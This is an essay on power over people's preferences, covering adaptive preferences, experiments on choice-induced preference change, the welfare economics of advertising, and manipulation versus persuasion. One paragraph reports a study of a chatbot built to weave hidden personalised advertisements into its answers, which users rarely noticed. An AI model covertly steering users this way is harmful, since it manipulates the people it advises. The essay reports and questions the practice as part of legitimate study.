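John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist, avoided the trouble over real interests in *The Anatomy of Power* (1983) by sorting power according to how it wins submission. Condign power threatens punishment and compensatory power offers a reward. Conditioned power changes what people believe, through deliberate persuasion and education or simply through the culture they grow up in. People who give way to punishment or payment know that they are giving way. Under conditioned power they often don't, because they are doing what seems right to them. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013) credits Galbraith with moving the debate from one actor affecting another to the wider society around them. (He is better known for applying the idea to advertising.)

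To say more exactly what changes, Baumann and Cramer separate preferences, which are fairly stable rankings, from goals, which depend on both preferences and what a person believes about the circumstances. A robber with a gun changes his victim's goal from keeping the wallet to handing it over. The victim's preferences stay the same, since he always ranked living without the wallet above dying with it. Power over the will, by contrast, changes the ranking itself.

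This distinction helps to explain which kinds of power the formal measures detect. The robber's threat takes away the option of keeping both wallet and life, so the victim's score falls. If someone instead offers him good money for his car, he gains an option and his score rises, even though Baumann and Cramer count effective offers as a form of power over him. If only his ranking of the options changes, his score stays the same, as with Ben.

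Social theorists describe four ways to influence what people want. An employer can arrange a workplace so that people become keener on their work. Someone can also influence a person's beliefs, emotions or self-confidence. For example, parents who teach a child to fear homosexuals can affect how the child later sees its own desires. A third way is possible because many preferences are vague. A man who wants to go to the theatre may not know whether he is drawn by the lead actor or the company, and a friend's suggestion can settle it. Finally, people have views about their own desires, as when a smoker wishes he didn't want a cigarette. A firm that preaches hard work can use such views to change what its staff want.

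Baumann and Cramer count any of this as power only if it runs one way. If Ben can talk Ana into a lunch as easily as she can talk him into one, neither has power over the other. Baumann and Cramer also speak of securing cooperation even against the other person's "rational freedom". They don't say how to recognise that, so they face much the same problem they found in Lukes's "relative autonomy".

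### What a measure would have to detect

To count what Ana did on the stairs, a measure has to include how she affects what Ben wants, and what he would have wanted if she had kept quiet. Recording what he orders, or even what he says he wants, isn't enough. If Ben takes the fish to please Ana but still longs for soup, she has power over his behaviour but hasn't changed his desire.

Removing one influencer and checking whether the desire changes can also fail. Suppose a second colleague praises the fish too, and either colleague's praise would have been enough. Ben still wants fish if only one of them is removed, so each scores zero although together they changed his mind. Lukes discusses cases with this structure and says that both people exercised power. A measure would have to try removing influences in combination.

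Such a measure would also have to score influence that nobody is using. Ana has the power to make Ben want rice even on days when she doesn't use it, and US Steel got its way in Gary for years mostly by being there. This requirement fits the existing measures quite well, since they already score what an agent could do. The measure would also need to score Ana's influence on Ben and Ben's influence on Ana separately. Otherwise, a persuasive colleague could get the same score as two friends who often change each other's minds.

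A measure should record separately whether the influence harmed Ben, because people who agree about what Ana did to his wants may still disagree about his interests. Hayward's homeowners are harder to fit in because the source of the influence is a mortgage rule that ended decades ago, so a measure that starts by naming an influencer has nobody to name. It would have to score the rule itself, by comparing what people want under it with what they would want under a different rule.

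## Does contentment show that power is absent?

People who can't have something often stop wanting it, even if nobody has persuaded them of anything. They may then look just like people who got what they wanted, so it is risky to presume, as Bachrach and Baratz did, that people without a grievance agree with the way things are.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and says that they are sour anyway. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster built on this story to give an account of adaptive preferences, which people form or change to fit a limited set of options, through a process they don't control. He was criticizing the form of utilitarianism that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour. But he only thinks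 so because he expects to go without them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

Wants can come to match options, or seem to, in ways other than sour grapes. Suppose Ben wants fish, but his canteen stops serving it, and a month later he is eating soup every day without complaint. He may be resigned, still wanting fish but no longer mentioning it. He may have learned that soup is good, having never given it a fair try before. Or he may have noticed that he was sulking and set out to develop a taste for soup, which Elster calls character planning. In the case of sour grapes, his liking for fish would have faded because there was no fish, without his noticing.

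| What happened to Ben | Does he want fish while there is none? | What does he take if fish comes back? |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation | Yes | Fish |
| Sour grapes | No | Fish |
| Learning | No | Soup |
| Character planning | Less than before, as he intended | Either, depending on his reasons |

The last column contains Elster's test for whether a preference comes from learning. Someone who has tried both lunches and prefers soup won't change his mind just because the menu changes. If he prefers soup only because the other lunch is unavailable, which is a case of sour grapes, his preference should reverse when that lunch returns.

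Sour grapes are harder to separate from character planning, since in both cases Ben's wants change because of what he can't have. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds several ways to tell them apart in Elster and rejects them all. One is that sour grapes work unconsciously. But so do hunger and tiredness, and they don't make a wish for food or sleep suspect. Another is that in character planning, a person's wants follow her views about what she ought to want. Colburn tests this with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, about a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have disobedient feelings. If she suppresses them, her wants will match her views, but it is doubtful that they will be any more her own.

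Colburn's own answer is that sour grapes depend on covert influence, where the explanation of the preference has to stay hidden from the person who has it. The fox can't say "I think they're sour because I can't reach them" and go on thinking they are sour, but someone training himself to like soup can explain exactly what he is doing and carry on.

None of this requires an influencer, and Elster used the point against Lukes. He doubted that rulers can often plant desires in their subjects on purpose. People with few options may make their peace with them unaided, and the fact that this suits the rulers doesn't show that they arranged it. If the canteen manager cuts the menu and Ben adapts, the manager has power over what Ben can eat, but the change in what Ben wants may be only a side effect. (A manager who knew that customers soon stop missing things could of course count on it.)

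### Widows who said they were well

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, used adaptation to argue against judging people's lives by how satisfied they are. His best-known evidence comes from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine killed perhaps three million people in Bengal. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, but only about 2.5 percent of the widows did, and none of the widows called her health indifferent. Widows were among the most deprived people in rural Bengal, so Sen thought they gave these answers because they had learned to expect very little, not because they were that much healthier.

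The contrast is very large, but it is weak evidence about what the widows wanted. The survey asked them how they were, not what they wished for, and a widow who thought it pointless to complain to an official might have said she was fine even if she was not. Self-reports alone also cannot rule out that the widowers really were sicker.

Sen later compared reported illness with life expectancy in Indian states. People in Kerala lived unusually long by Indian standards and reported the most illness, while people in Bihar died much younger and reported the least. Life expectancy doesn't depend on what people say about their health, so it shows that the reports were misleading. They probably reflected mistaken beliefs more than altered wants, since people with more schooling and more doctors are better at recognising an illness.

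Martha Nussbaum's examples are more directly about wants. One is Jayamma, who spent much of her life carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala. The men earned more for lighter work and could move up to better jobs, but the women could not. Jayamma didn't protest, because she saw this as the way things were. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that adaptation takes different forms, and that Elster described one in which a person rejects a wish she can't fulfil. Unlike the fox, who had wanted the grapes, Jayamma may never have wanted a man's wages.

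Sen and Nussbaum conclude that we should look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. This approach is much like the goal-averaging measures. Jayamma can't get the better job, and that counts against her situation whether or not she minds.

### Do wants follow options?

The oldest line of experiments deals with something milder than deprivation. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods such as toasters, let each of them choose one of two items to keep, and then asked them to rate the goods again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that clash. On this account, people find it unpleasant to remember the good points of the item they turned down, so they come to think less of it.

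Psychologists repeated this for fifty years before Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the same result can appear when nobody's taste has changed. Suppose people rank 15 art prints and then choose between the ones they put 7th and 9th. First rankings are a bit careless, so suppose also that a quarter of people really prefer the print they put 9th. Everyone chooses the print they really prefer, then ranks the two in the correct order the second time. For three quarters of people, the rankings stay the same. For the rest, the chosen print rises two places and the rejected one falls two, which makes a "spread" of 4. The average spread is therefore 1, and a researcher would report that choosing had changed people's preferences.

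To find out how much this matters, Chen and Risen asked some people to choose after the first ranking and others only after the second, when the choice could no longer affect the rankings. In a study of 80 people, the average spread was 2.20 places for those who chose earlier and 1.75 for those who chose later, a difference that could easily be chance. In a study of 100 people who expected to take home the print they chose, the figures were 1.94 and 0.94, a borderline result (p = 0.06). So between about half and four fifths of the apparent effect appeared in people who had not yet chosen. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi later found a mistake in the theorem that Chen and Risen had offered in support, though a version of it holds in a particular case and the two experiments don't depend on the theorem.

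Researchers then redesigned their studies to avoid the problem. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 of the redesigned studies, with 2,191 people, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). It found no sign that selective publication explained the effect. Choosing therefore seems to change preferences modestly.

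The cause of the effect is less clear. Lee and Holyoak (2024) connect it with "value refinement", the idea that people work out how much they like things while deciding. That would make it closer to learning than to sour grapes. Choosing may also not be enough by itself to produce the effect. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) showed people a lottery next to one that was obviously better or obviously worse, so that they rejected or chose it for reasons unrelated to taste. In each of eight later pairs, people chose between a lottery they had seen this way and a new one. They picked the earlier lottery 6.05 times out of 8 on average if they had chosen it before, and 6.02 times if they had rejected it. With 586 people in the analysis, this is good evidence that an easy choice between gambles has little or no effect. Alós-Ferrer and Granic didn't test hard choices,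 in which people give up something they would have liked.

A 2024 replication also cast doubt on the dissonance explanation. The study involved 39 laboratories and nearly 4,900 people, and students wrote essays in favour of higher tuition fees. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, those who could choose whether to write were no more likely to change their attitude than those who were told to. Dissonance theory predicts more change among those with a choice, because people have less to justify when they are only following orders.

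Brehm's women could have had the other toaster, but the fox had no choice. Only a few experiments test the fox's situation by taking something away from people. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told American volunteers about a government plan to ban the use of phones while driving. Some read that the ban was certain, and others that officials might still vote it down. For comparison, half of the volunteers read the same material about India. People who read that a ban in their own country was certain said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. Those who read that it might fail said that it mattered more, even when the chance of failure was quite small. News about India had neither effect. An earlier study of 76 students found a similar pattern in attitudes to lower speed limits, but only among those who drove often.

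These studies were small. The 258 volunteers in the phone study were split into eight groups of about 32 people, and they gave their ratings just after reading a short text. If the pattern holds for more important freedoms, though, contentment would be a poor sign of freedom, because people would object least where control is most secure. The pattern would also complicate Lukes's favourite evidence, which is what people do when control loosens. Someone who demands a freedom once the regime looks unstable may have wanted it all along, or may now want it more because it has come within reach.

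Kristin Laurin later studied real changes, and the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes three. San Franciscans she surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles liked it better than those she surveyed just before. Americans, including many who had wanted another candidate, thought better of Donald Trump's presidency in the three days after his inauguration than they had beforehand. When Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers lowered their estimates of what share of their smoking they had done there before the ban. They seem to have revised their memories to make the loss look smaller.

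Pedersen (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, summarises six experiments by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States. In most of them, people took a practice test and received good or bad feedback at random. Those who got bad feedback predicted that a top score would make them less happy than those who got good feedback predicted. But when everyone then received a top score on the real test, the two groups were equally happy. The main exception was people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them. Most of the others had underestimated how much they would enjoy a top score, so their lack of enthusiasm was a poor guide to what they would gain from success.

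Together, the experiments make it plausible that sour grapes is a common habit with a modest effect. But they cover only minutes, days or weeks, and the losses are small. Nobody has run an experiment on a lifetime of low wages, so what happened to Jayamma's wants remains a matter of interpretation.

### Two ways to score Ben

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin ran into the same difficulty with freedom. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he described freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants to do. He later saw that, by this definition, you could become freer by getting rid of a desire that was blocked, and a master could make his slave perfectly free by training him to want nothing that slavery denies him. In 1969 Berlin therefore changed the definition so that freedom depends on how many options are open to a person, whether or not he wants to take them. Learning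 to want only what you can get may make you happier or safer, but in Berlin's view it doesn't make you freer.

Goal-averaging measures use a fixed distribution of goals, so nobody can raise Ben's score by lowering his hopes. This fits Berlin's later view. If the distribution instead followed Ben's actual goal, his score would just be the chance that he gets the lunch he wants.

| | POWER, fixed distribution | Human power metric, fixed distribution, in bits | Chance of getting what he now wants |
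|---|---|---|---|
| Three lunches, Ben wants fish | 3/4 | 1.58 | 1 |
| Only soup, Ben still wants fish | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only soup, Ben has come to want soup | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Three lunches, Ana has talked Ben into wanting soup | 3/4 | 1.58 | 1 |

The third row is the lunch version of the contented slave example. If the distribution follows Ben's goal, his score falls from 1 to 0 when the menu shrinks and returns to 1 when he adapts, although he still has no choice. With the fixed distribution, his score falls when the menu shrinks and stays down after he adapts.

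But this protection has a drawback, because the fixed scores in the third row are the same whether Ben learned to like soup, trained himself to like it, came to like it out of sour grapes or listened to Ana. Letting the distribution move doesn't reveal Ana's influence either. In the fourth row she has changed what he wants, and his score is 1, as it was before she spoke. When the score does respond to a change of goal, as between the second row and the third, it counts the change as a gain in power.

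A compromise between the two has both faults. Suppose half of the weight goes to Ben's actual goal and the other half is spread evenly over the three lunches. With the full menu, his chance of success is 1. When only soup is left and he wants fish, it falls to 1/6, and if he comes to want soup, it rises to 2/3. By this measure, he recovers most of his power by giving up on fish, and we still can't tell who changed his mind. We could instead keep all the weight on what Ben wanted before the menu changed. That avoids the false recovery, but if he has discovered for himself that soup is better, he still scores 0 even though he is eating his favourite lunch.

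Elster thought Berlin had gone too far by leaving wants out altogether, since an option that nobody cares about adds little to anyone's freedom. He proposed counting the things that a person is free to do and *autonomously* wants to do, weighted by their importance. This would exclude the slave's trained wants and keep Ben's honest discovery, but it requires a way to recognise an autonomous want, which Elster didn't have. As Colburn complains, Elster treated autonomy as whatever is left after we remove the wants that came about in a bad way, without settling what makes a way bad. Anyone using such a measure would need to know the history of every want they counted.

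### Is there anything wrong with adapting?

Several philosophers think this suspicion of adapted wants has gone too far. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences others dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who hoped to be a concert pianist but became a contented piano teacher has fitted her wants to her options, and it would be strange to tell her that her contentment doesn't count. Bruckner would ask whether she endorses the preference when she reflects on it.

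Friedman's obedient wife is a difficult case because she would endorse her obedience, since her upbringing shaped her opinions as well as her wants. Colburn's test helps by having her also reflect on where the preference came from. The piano teacher passes this test too, because she can acknowledge that she came to love teaching because her concert career fell through, and still love it. But the wife might also pass, if she knows how she was brought up and approves of it. Reflection can identify wants that depend on ignorance of their origin, but not wants that were instilled along with the beliefs that support them.

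Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they don't wish to be different, and others sometimes explain this away as adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes, who writes about disability, replies that a majority could dismiss what any minority says about itself in the same way. A gay man in a hostile society might have an easier life if he were straight, but we don't conclude that he is deceiving himself when he is glad to be gay. Explaining contentment as adaptation convinces only people who have already decided that the condition is bad, and they need a separate argument for that.

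Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), doubts that people with adaptive preferences generally lack autonomy. A mother who eats last and least may want food as much as anyone, but depend on her husband's family for housing and have concluded that she cannot get a better bargain. She is then resigned or acting strategically, and an outsider who thinks her desires are damaged will try to change them when he should be improving the bargain. Khader still calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions and would probably change in better ones. She wants outsiders to treat such a preference as a reason to talk to the person, not to overrule her. Her definition requires an account of flourishing, so it reopens the argument over Lukes's idea of real interests.

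These critics have a strong case against using adaptation to discredit what people want. Almost everyone's wants have adapted to something, so adaptation alone can't make a want defective. But their case doesn't apply to counting the options a person has. A building without a ramp keeps a wheelchair user out whether she minds or not, and we can record that and still believe her when she says she has a good life. Sen and Nussbaum likewise don't need to show that Jayamma's wants are defective to object that the better jobs at the kiln are closed to her.

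### What contentment is evidence of

If Ben is sincerely content with his soup, that is good evidence that nobody is keeping him from the lunch he now wants. It is therefore evidence that the kind of power Dahl looked for in open disputes is absent. We need to see the menu and find out who wrote it to learn whether anyone has power over Ben's options.

To learn whether anyone has power over what he wants, we need to know how he came to want it. If he stopped wanting fish only after it left the menu, the likely cause is sour grapes or learning, and we could put fish back on the menu for a week to see which. If he stopped wanting it while it was still available, the menu can't be the reason, and we should find out who had been talking to him. Putting fish back on the menu wouldn't reveal Ana's influence. If she has given him a lasting taste for soup, he will pass up the fish just as he would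 if he had discovered soup for himself. To tell those two cases apart, we would have to know what he would have wanted if she had said nothing.

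## Can welfare be judged when sellers shape wants?

A seller who wants Ben to eat more fish can put up posters on the stairs. Economists would normally judge the result by how well Ben satisfies his preferences, but the posters are meant to change those preferences. Preferences that depend on the economic or social arrangement being evaluated are called endogenous, and they make it harder to judge by the usual methods whether people are better off.

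### Why economists hold tastes still

Economists' usual test comes from Vilfredo Pareto. A change is an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, judged by each person's own preferences. Economists like this test because no official or professor has to say what is good for anyone else. But it requires each person to have a single ranking that covers the situations both before and after the change.

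Suppose that Ben prefers soup and eats it without the posters, but prefers fish and eats it with them. Each arrangement is better according to the preferences it produces, because it gives him the meal he then prefers, so the test can't be used to determine which arrangement is better.

Steedman, in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* (2011), considers ranking the situations before and after advertising by both the buyers' old preferences and their new ones, in the hope that the rankings agree. Sometimes they must, as in one of Steedman's models, where a group of sellers gives up some of its own goods to promote what it sells. The promotion raises the price of what they sell so much that they end up consuming more of everything. The total supply of goods hasn't grown, so the buyers have less of everything, and they are worse off by their old tastes, their new tastes or any others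 that favour having more.

That model is a special case, and even agreement may not settle the matter. If the posters correct a false belief about fish, Ben's later preferences are better informed and perhaps deserve more weight. Steedman asks what we should then do about a change that is slightly good by the informed ranking but terrible by the uninformed one.

### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

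The best-known attack on the economists' assumption is *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* (1958). Galbraith rejected the belief that a rich country should keep giving priority to producing more. People defend production because it satisfies wants, but he argued that this defence fails if production also creates those wants. It can do so passively, when a neighbour's new car makes someone want one, or actively, through advertising. Wants then depend on the process that satisfies them, which Galbraith called the dependence effect. He concluded that we can't assume people are better off when output is higher, since they may simply have more wants to satisfy.

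John Kenneth Galbraith compared economists to a man who collects money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor keeps knocking down pedestrians to fill them. He also thought that created wants can't be very urgent, because hungry people don't need advertising to make them want food.

Friedrich Hayek, in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), agreed that other people create most of our wants, and thought the innate ones were probably limited to food, shelter and sex. But he argued that a want isn't unimportant just because other people created it, since that would make nearly everything we call culture unimportant. For example, nobody wanted novels before there were any, and schools deliberately give children a taste for literature.

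This defeats the claim about urgency, and Galbraith's own story supports the objection, since a pedestrian with a broken leg needs a bed urgently whoever ran him over. But Hayek's reply doesn't address another point in the story, which is that the doctor does no good overall by breaking legs and then mending them, even though treating a broken leg is worthwhile. So we need to compare creating and satisfying a want with doing neither. Most readers would say they gained from acquiring a taste for Jane Austen, but they would be using that acquired taste to judge.

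Hayek also argued that although each producer tries to shape what consumers want, its rivals do too, and the example of friends and neighbours has more influence than any of them. He conceded that Galbraith would have a point if a producer could deliberately determine what people want, but denied that any producer can.

Rivalry between sellers protects buyers less than Hayek suggests. Competing hat makers may cancel out each other's efforts over whose hat to buy, but they all encourage people to wear hats. Steedman notes that British hat makers once advertised hats in general. Hayek's point about friends has better support. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, cites a 1955 study by Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in which personal contact did considerably more than advertising to make people change brands. This is reassuring about posters, at least those of the 1950s, but less so about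 Ana, because she is a personal contact.

### Markets can change people without persuading them

Samuel Bowles, an economist, argues that economic institutions shape preferences even when nobody sets out to persuade. His survey describes five ways this can happen:

- People may choose differently from the same options when they meet them in a market.
- Payment can change whether someone enjoys a task for its own sake.
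- Markets affect how often the same people meet again, and so whether it pays to be known as trustworthy.
- Work trains habits of mind that people carry into the rest of life.
- The economy influences who brings up and teaches children.

Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people group tasks for less than four hours. The participants' attitudes to family and way of life shifted, though the experimenters had mentioned neither. Robert Edgerton compared tribes that lived mainly by farming with tribes that lived mainly by herding. Farmers in a herding tribe valued independence almost twice as much as farmers in farming tribes, which suggests that a community's main livelihood affects even members who make their living another way. The tribes may have differed in other ways, and Bowles admits that few of his five effects have evidence that would convince a determined sceptic.

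If he is right, a government choosing between a market and a public service is also partly choosing the preferences by which people will later judge its decision. Bowles proposes a partial solution. One person's preferences affect others. People benefit from a generous neighbour and are harmed by one who smokes, but no contract covers either effect. Markets may therefore produce too few generous people, much as they produce too much pollution. So the public has a reason to care how people acquire their preferences, even if it doesn't decide which preferences are best for those who have them. But we would still measure the benefit to the neighbours by their own preferences, which the same institutions have shaped.

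### Judging by tastes before and after

In *Advertising and Welfare* (1976, published in a journal in 1978), Dixit and Norman tried to judge advertising without deciding whether people's tastes before or after it are the right ones. They valued what people consumed both before and after the advertising, first by one set of tastes and then by the other.

Suppose a single stall sells fish lunches, which cost it £2 each to make. In a month, Ben would pay up to £9 for his first lunch, £8 for his second, and £1 less for each further lunch. The stall earns most by charging £6. Ben buys four (the fourth is only just worth it to him), and the stall makes £16. It then runs a campaign that makes every lunch worth £4 more to him. Its most profitable price rises to £8, Ben buys six, and the stall makes £36 before paying for the campaign.

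| | By Ben's old tastes | By Ben's new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Before: value of 4 lunches, minus the £24 he pays | £6 | £22 |
| After: value of 6 lunches, minus the £48 he pays | −£9 | £15 |
| Change for Ben | −£15 | −£7 |
| Change for the stall, before the campaign's cost | +£20 | +£20 |
| Total change, before the campaign's cost | +£5 | +£13 |

Ben loses by either standard, because he pays more for lunches he would have bought anyway. Whether there is an overall gain depends on the cost of the campaign. If it costs £3, there is a gain of £2 by his old tastes and £10 by his new ones. If it costs £10, the standards conflict, with a loss of £5 by his old tastes and a gain of £3 by his new ones. If it costs £16, there is a loss by both standards, but the stall will still run the campaign because it gains £4 after paying for it.

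The last case illustrates Dixit and Norman's main result. Of the stall's extra £20, £8 comes from charging £2 more for each of the four lunches Ben was already buying. That money only moves from Ben to the stall, but the stall counts it as a gain when deciding how much to advertise. Dixit and Norman showed that a monopolist whose advertising raises its price therefore advertises too much, even judged by the tastes the advertising created. They found the case for excessive advertising to be stronger in markets with several firms.

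This result doesn't require a choice between the two standards because it concerns small changes. In the example, the verdicts differ by £8, which is two extra lunches times £4 of extra value per lunch. If Ben could buy fractions of a lunch, a campaign a tenth as strong would add 40p of value per lunch and a fifth of a lunch, and the verdicts would differ by only 8p. So the two standards nearly agree about slightly more or slightly less advertising. They can still differ widely on a campaign that changes someone's tastes greatly, the kind that worried Galbraith.

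The result also depends on advertising raising prices. Bagwell's (2003) survey of the field, *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, found mixed evidence for this in markets with several firms. Advertising can lower prices by informing people about cheaper sellers or by increasing sales enough to reduce the seller's cost per item.

Shapiro (1980), in a comment also called *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that the argument fails when there is more than one consumer. Suppose the stall has one lunch left at £6. Dora would pay £7 for it and Emil £5, so Dora buys it. After a campaign that changes only Emil's tastes, he would pay £12, the price goes up to £8, and he buys it instead. Judged by the later tastes, the lunch has gone to someone who values it £5 more than Dora does. Dixit and Norman's method doesn't count this gain because the number of lunches hasn't changed.

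### Advertisements as something people consume

Ben's first lunch is worth £13 by his new tastes, instead of £9. Dixit and Norman don't count the extra £4 as a gain, because they use the same tastes to value lunches before and after. Becker and Murphy (1993) can count it, because in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* they assume that Ben's tastes never change and that they include tastes for advertisements. Having more of either the advertisement or the product makes the other more attractive, as with popcorn and a film. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, they ask why anyone who thinks that advertisements shift tastes doesn't think the same of horror films or opera tickets.

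With fixed tastes, the usual test works again. We can compare four lunches without the campaign, which leave Ben £6 ahead, with six lunches and the campaign, which leave him £15 ahead. He gains £9 and the stall gains £20, so the campaign is worth running at any cost below £29. The stall won't pay more than £20, so on this view it may advertise too *little*. The same campaign now has three different values:

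| How we value the campaign | Most it could cost and still be worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Ben's old tastes throughout | £5 |
| Ben's new tastes throughout | £13 |
| Fixed tastes that include the campaign, if it does him no other harm | £29 |

The condition in the last row matters because a campaign can also sell fish by making Ben miserable without it. Suppose it makes him feel £30 worse each month, and each fish lunch takes away £4 of that. He would buy six lunches at £8, as before, but end up £21 worse off than without the campaign. Even if the campaign cost nothing, he and the stall together would lose £1. We can't tell from sales which kind of campaign it was, because sales reflect only how much better off Ben is with a lunch than without one.

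Becker and Murphy think that many advertisements lower people's well-being while raising demand, by causing anxiety, envy or guilt. They also think that television companies provide programmes to compensate viewers for sitting through advertisements. So we could judge an advertisement's effect on welfare by what people would pay to avoid it. That works best when they can avoid it, which is hard with a billboard on the way to work.

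Becker and Murphy get a clear method by ruling out what worried Galbraith, that sellers shape people's wants. They can treat any change in what someone does as a response to a new good. On the stairs, Ana gave Ben praise to go with his fish, and they assume this changed nothing about what he wants. Their theory is useful for a jeans advertisement that makes the jeans more fun to wear, but it can't help us decide whether an influence has changed someone's tastes, because it assumes that none ever does.

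### Using what you wish did not exist

A product can also make life worse for people who go without it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this among college students who used TikTok and Instagram, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Economists usually value a free service by asking how much someone would need to be paid to give it up while everybody else keeps it. But a student who quits TikTok while friends stay on it also misses what they are talking about. The researchers therefore also asked students how much they would accept, or pay, for everyone to quit together, with real money at stake.

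In the 2023 version of the paper, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks on their own, and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid an average of $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. The usual measure therefore shows a benefit where the fuller one shows a harm. The participants were students, who were not a cross-section of users, and they were valuing a few weeks' absence rather than a world in which the platforms had never existed.

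A student whose tastes never change may rank "nobody uses TikTok" first, "everyone including me" second and "everyone but me" last. She would then choose to use TikTok if everyone else did, even though she would prefer that nobody used it. So even a free choice by someone with fixed preferences can be poor evidence that a product has made her better off.

Other experiments suggest that people use social media more than they themselves think they should. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), paid a random group of Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day for the participants, and their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. They continued to use Facebook less after the payments ended. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, in *Digital Addiction* (2022), let people set limits on their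 own future screen time, which reduced their use substantially. Using a model fitted to the experiment, they estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. That estimate assumes that people are right when they set a limit and mistaken when they would exceed it.

### When choices conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, designed a way to judge welfare that doesn't take sides in such a conflict. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions. These are features of the situation, such as the time of the choice or which option is the default, that affect what someone chooses but shouldn't affect how we judge the result. They count x as better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. They proved that, under weak assumptions, these rankings never form a cycle.

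Suppose Ben takes soup when Ana is quiet and fish when she praises it, but never takes rice when he could have either. If we treat her praise as an ancillary condition, the criterion counts soup and fish as better for him than rice, but doesn't rank one above the other. This seems sensible. But in the original example, Ana could also talk him into rice, and then the criterion doesn't rank any lunch above another. The more easily she can influence him, the less useful the criterion is for judging whether she has made him worse off.

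It is also unclear whether Ana's praise is an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. If the praise only affects Ben's decision, it is an ancillary condition. If it makes the fish taste better to him, it is part of the lunch, as Becker and Murphy would treat it.

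Bernheim and Rangel let us discard some choices before making the comparison, such as those people make when someone has confused or manipulated them. If we discard the days when Ana speaks, soup is better than fish. But if we decide that she was informing him and instead discard the days when she is quiet, fish is better, so the ranking now depends on what we think of her methods.

Advertising inside AI assistants makes this choice a practical one. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers, and tested it on 179 people. The participants had trouble noticing the advertisements and preferred the answers with hidden ones. Hayek's shopper could see rival displays and what the neighbours had bought, but someone who asks an assistant for advice may see only the products it mentions. If we accept the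 participants' preference as it stands, the hidden advertisements improved the service. To set that preference aside, we would have to explain what is wrong with hiding an advertisement in an answer that people like.

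## What separates manipulation from persuasion and teaching?

A company that hides advertisements in a chatbot's answers changes what people want, and so does a good literature teacher. A measure that counted every change of mind would not distinguish between them, and might well give the teacher the higher score. So we need a way to identify the objectionable kind of influence, which most people call manipulation.

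The philosopher Joseph Raz's description of manipulation explains why formal measures of power miss it. Manipulation, unlike coercion, "does not interfere with a person's options" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). Instead, it perverts the way she makes decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals. Philosophers disagree about which influences do this, and four cases help show where they differ. In each, Ben chooses fish when he could have had soup.

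- A selective argument: Ana tells Ben that the fish came in this morning and that the cook is proud of it. Both things are true. She doesn't mention that it is full of bones, which he hates.
- Flattery: Ana tells Ben that people with a palate like his always choose the fish. She thinks his palate is ordinary. He can tell that she is flattering him, but he enjoys it.
- A default: The canteen's ordering app comes with fish already ticked, because the manager wants to sell more of it. Ben could change it with one tap but usually doesn't bother.
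- A long education: Ben's teachers gave him small portions of fish from the age of five and praised him for finishing them. Later they taught him to cook it and explained why it was good for him, and he could argue with them. By sixteen he liked fish best.

### Getting round someone's reason

Everyday tactics like flattery, sulking and guilt trips don't switch off anyone's reasoning. It is natural to define manipulation as influence that bypasses people's reason, and persuasion as influence that appeals to it, but applied strictly, that definition leaves out nearly all of these tactics. It fits subliminal advertising better. If a message that flashed by too fast to notice could make Ben want fish, nobody would call that persuasion, though such messages probably don't work that well.

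If we loosen the definition of manipulation to cover any influence other than rational argument, it includes too much. Dressing up for a job interview gives the employer very little evidence of what the applicant is like from day to day, and a gruesome film about texting while driving may contain no new information, but neither seems manipulative.

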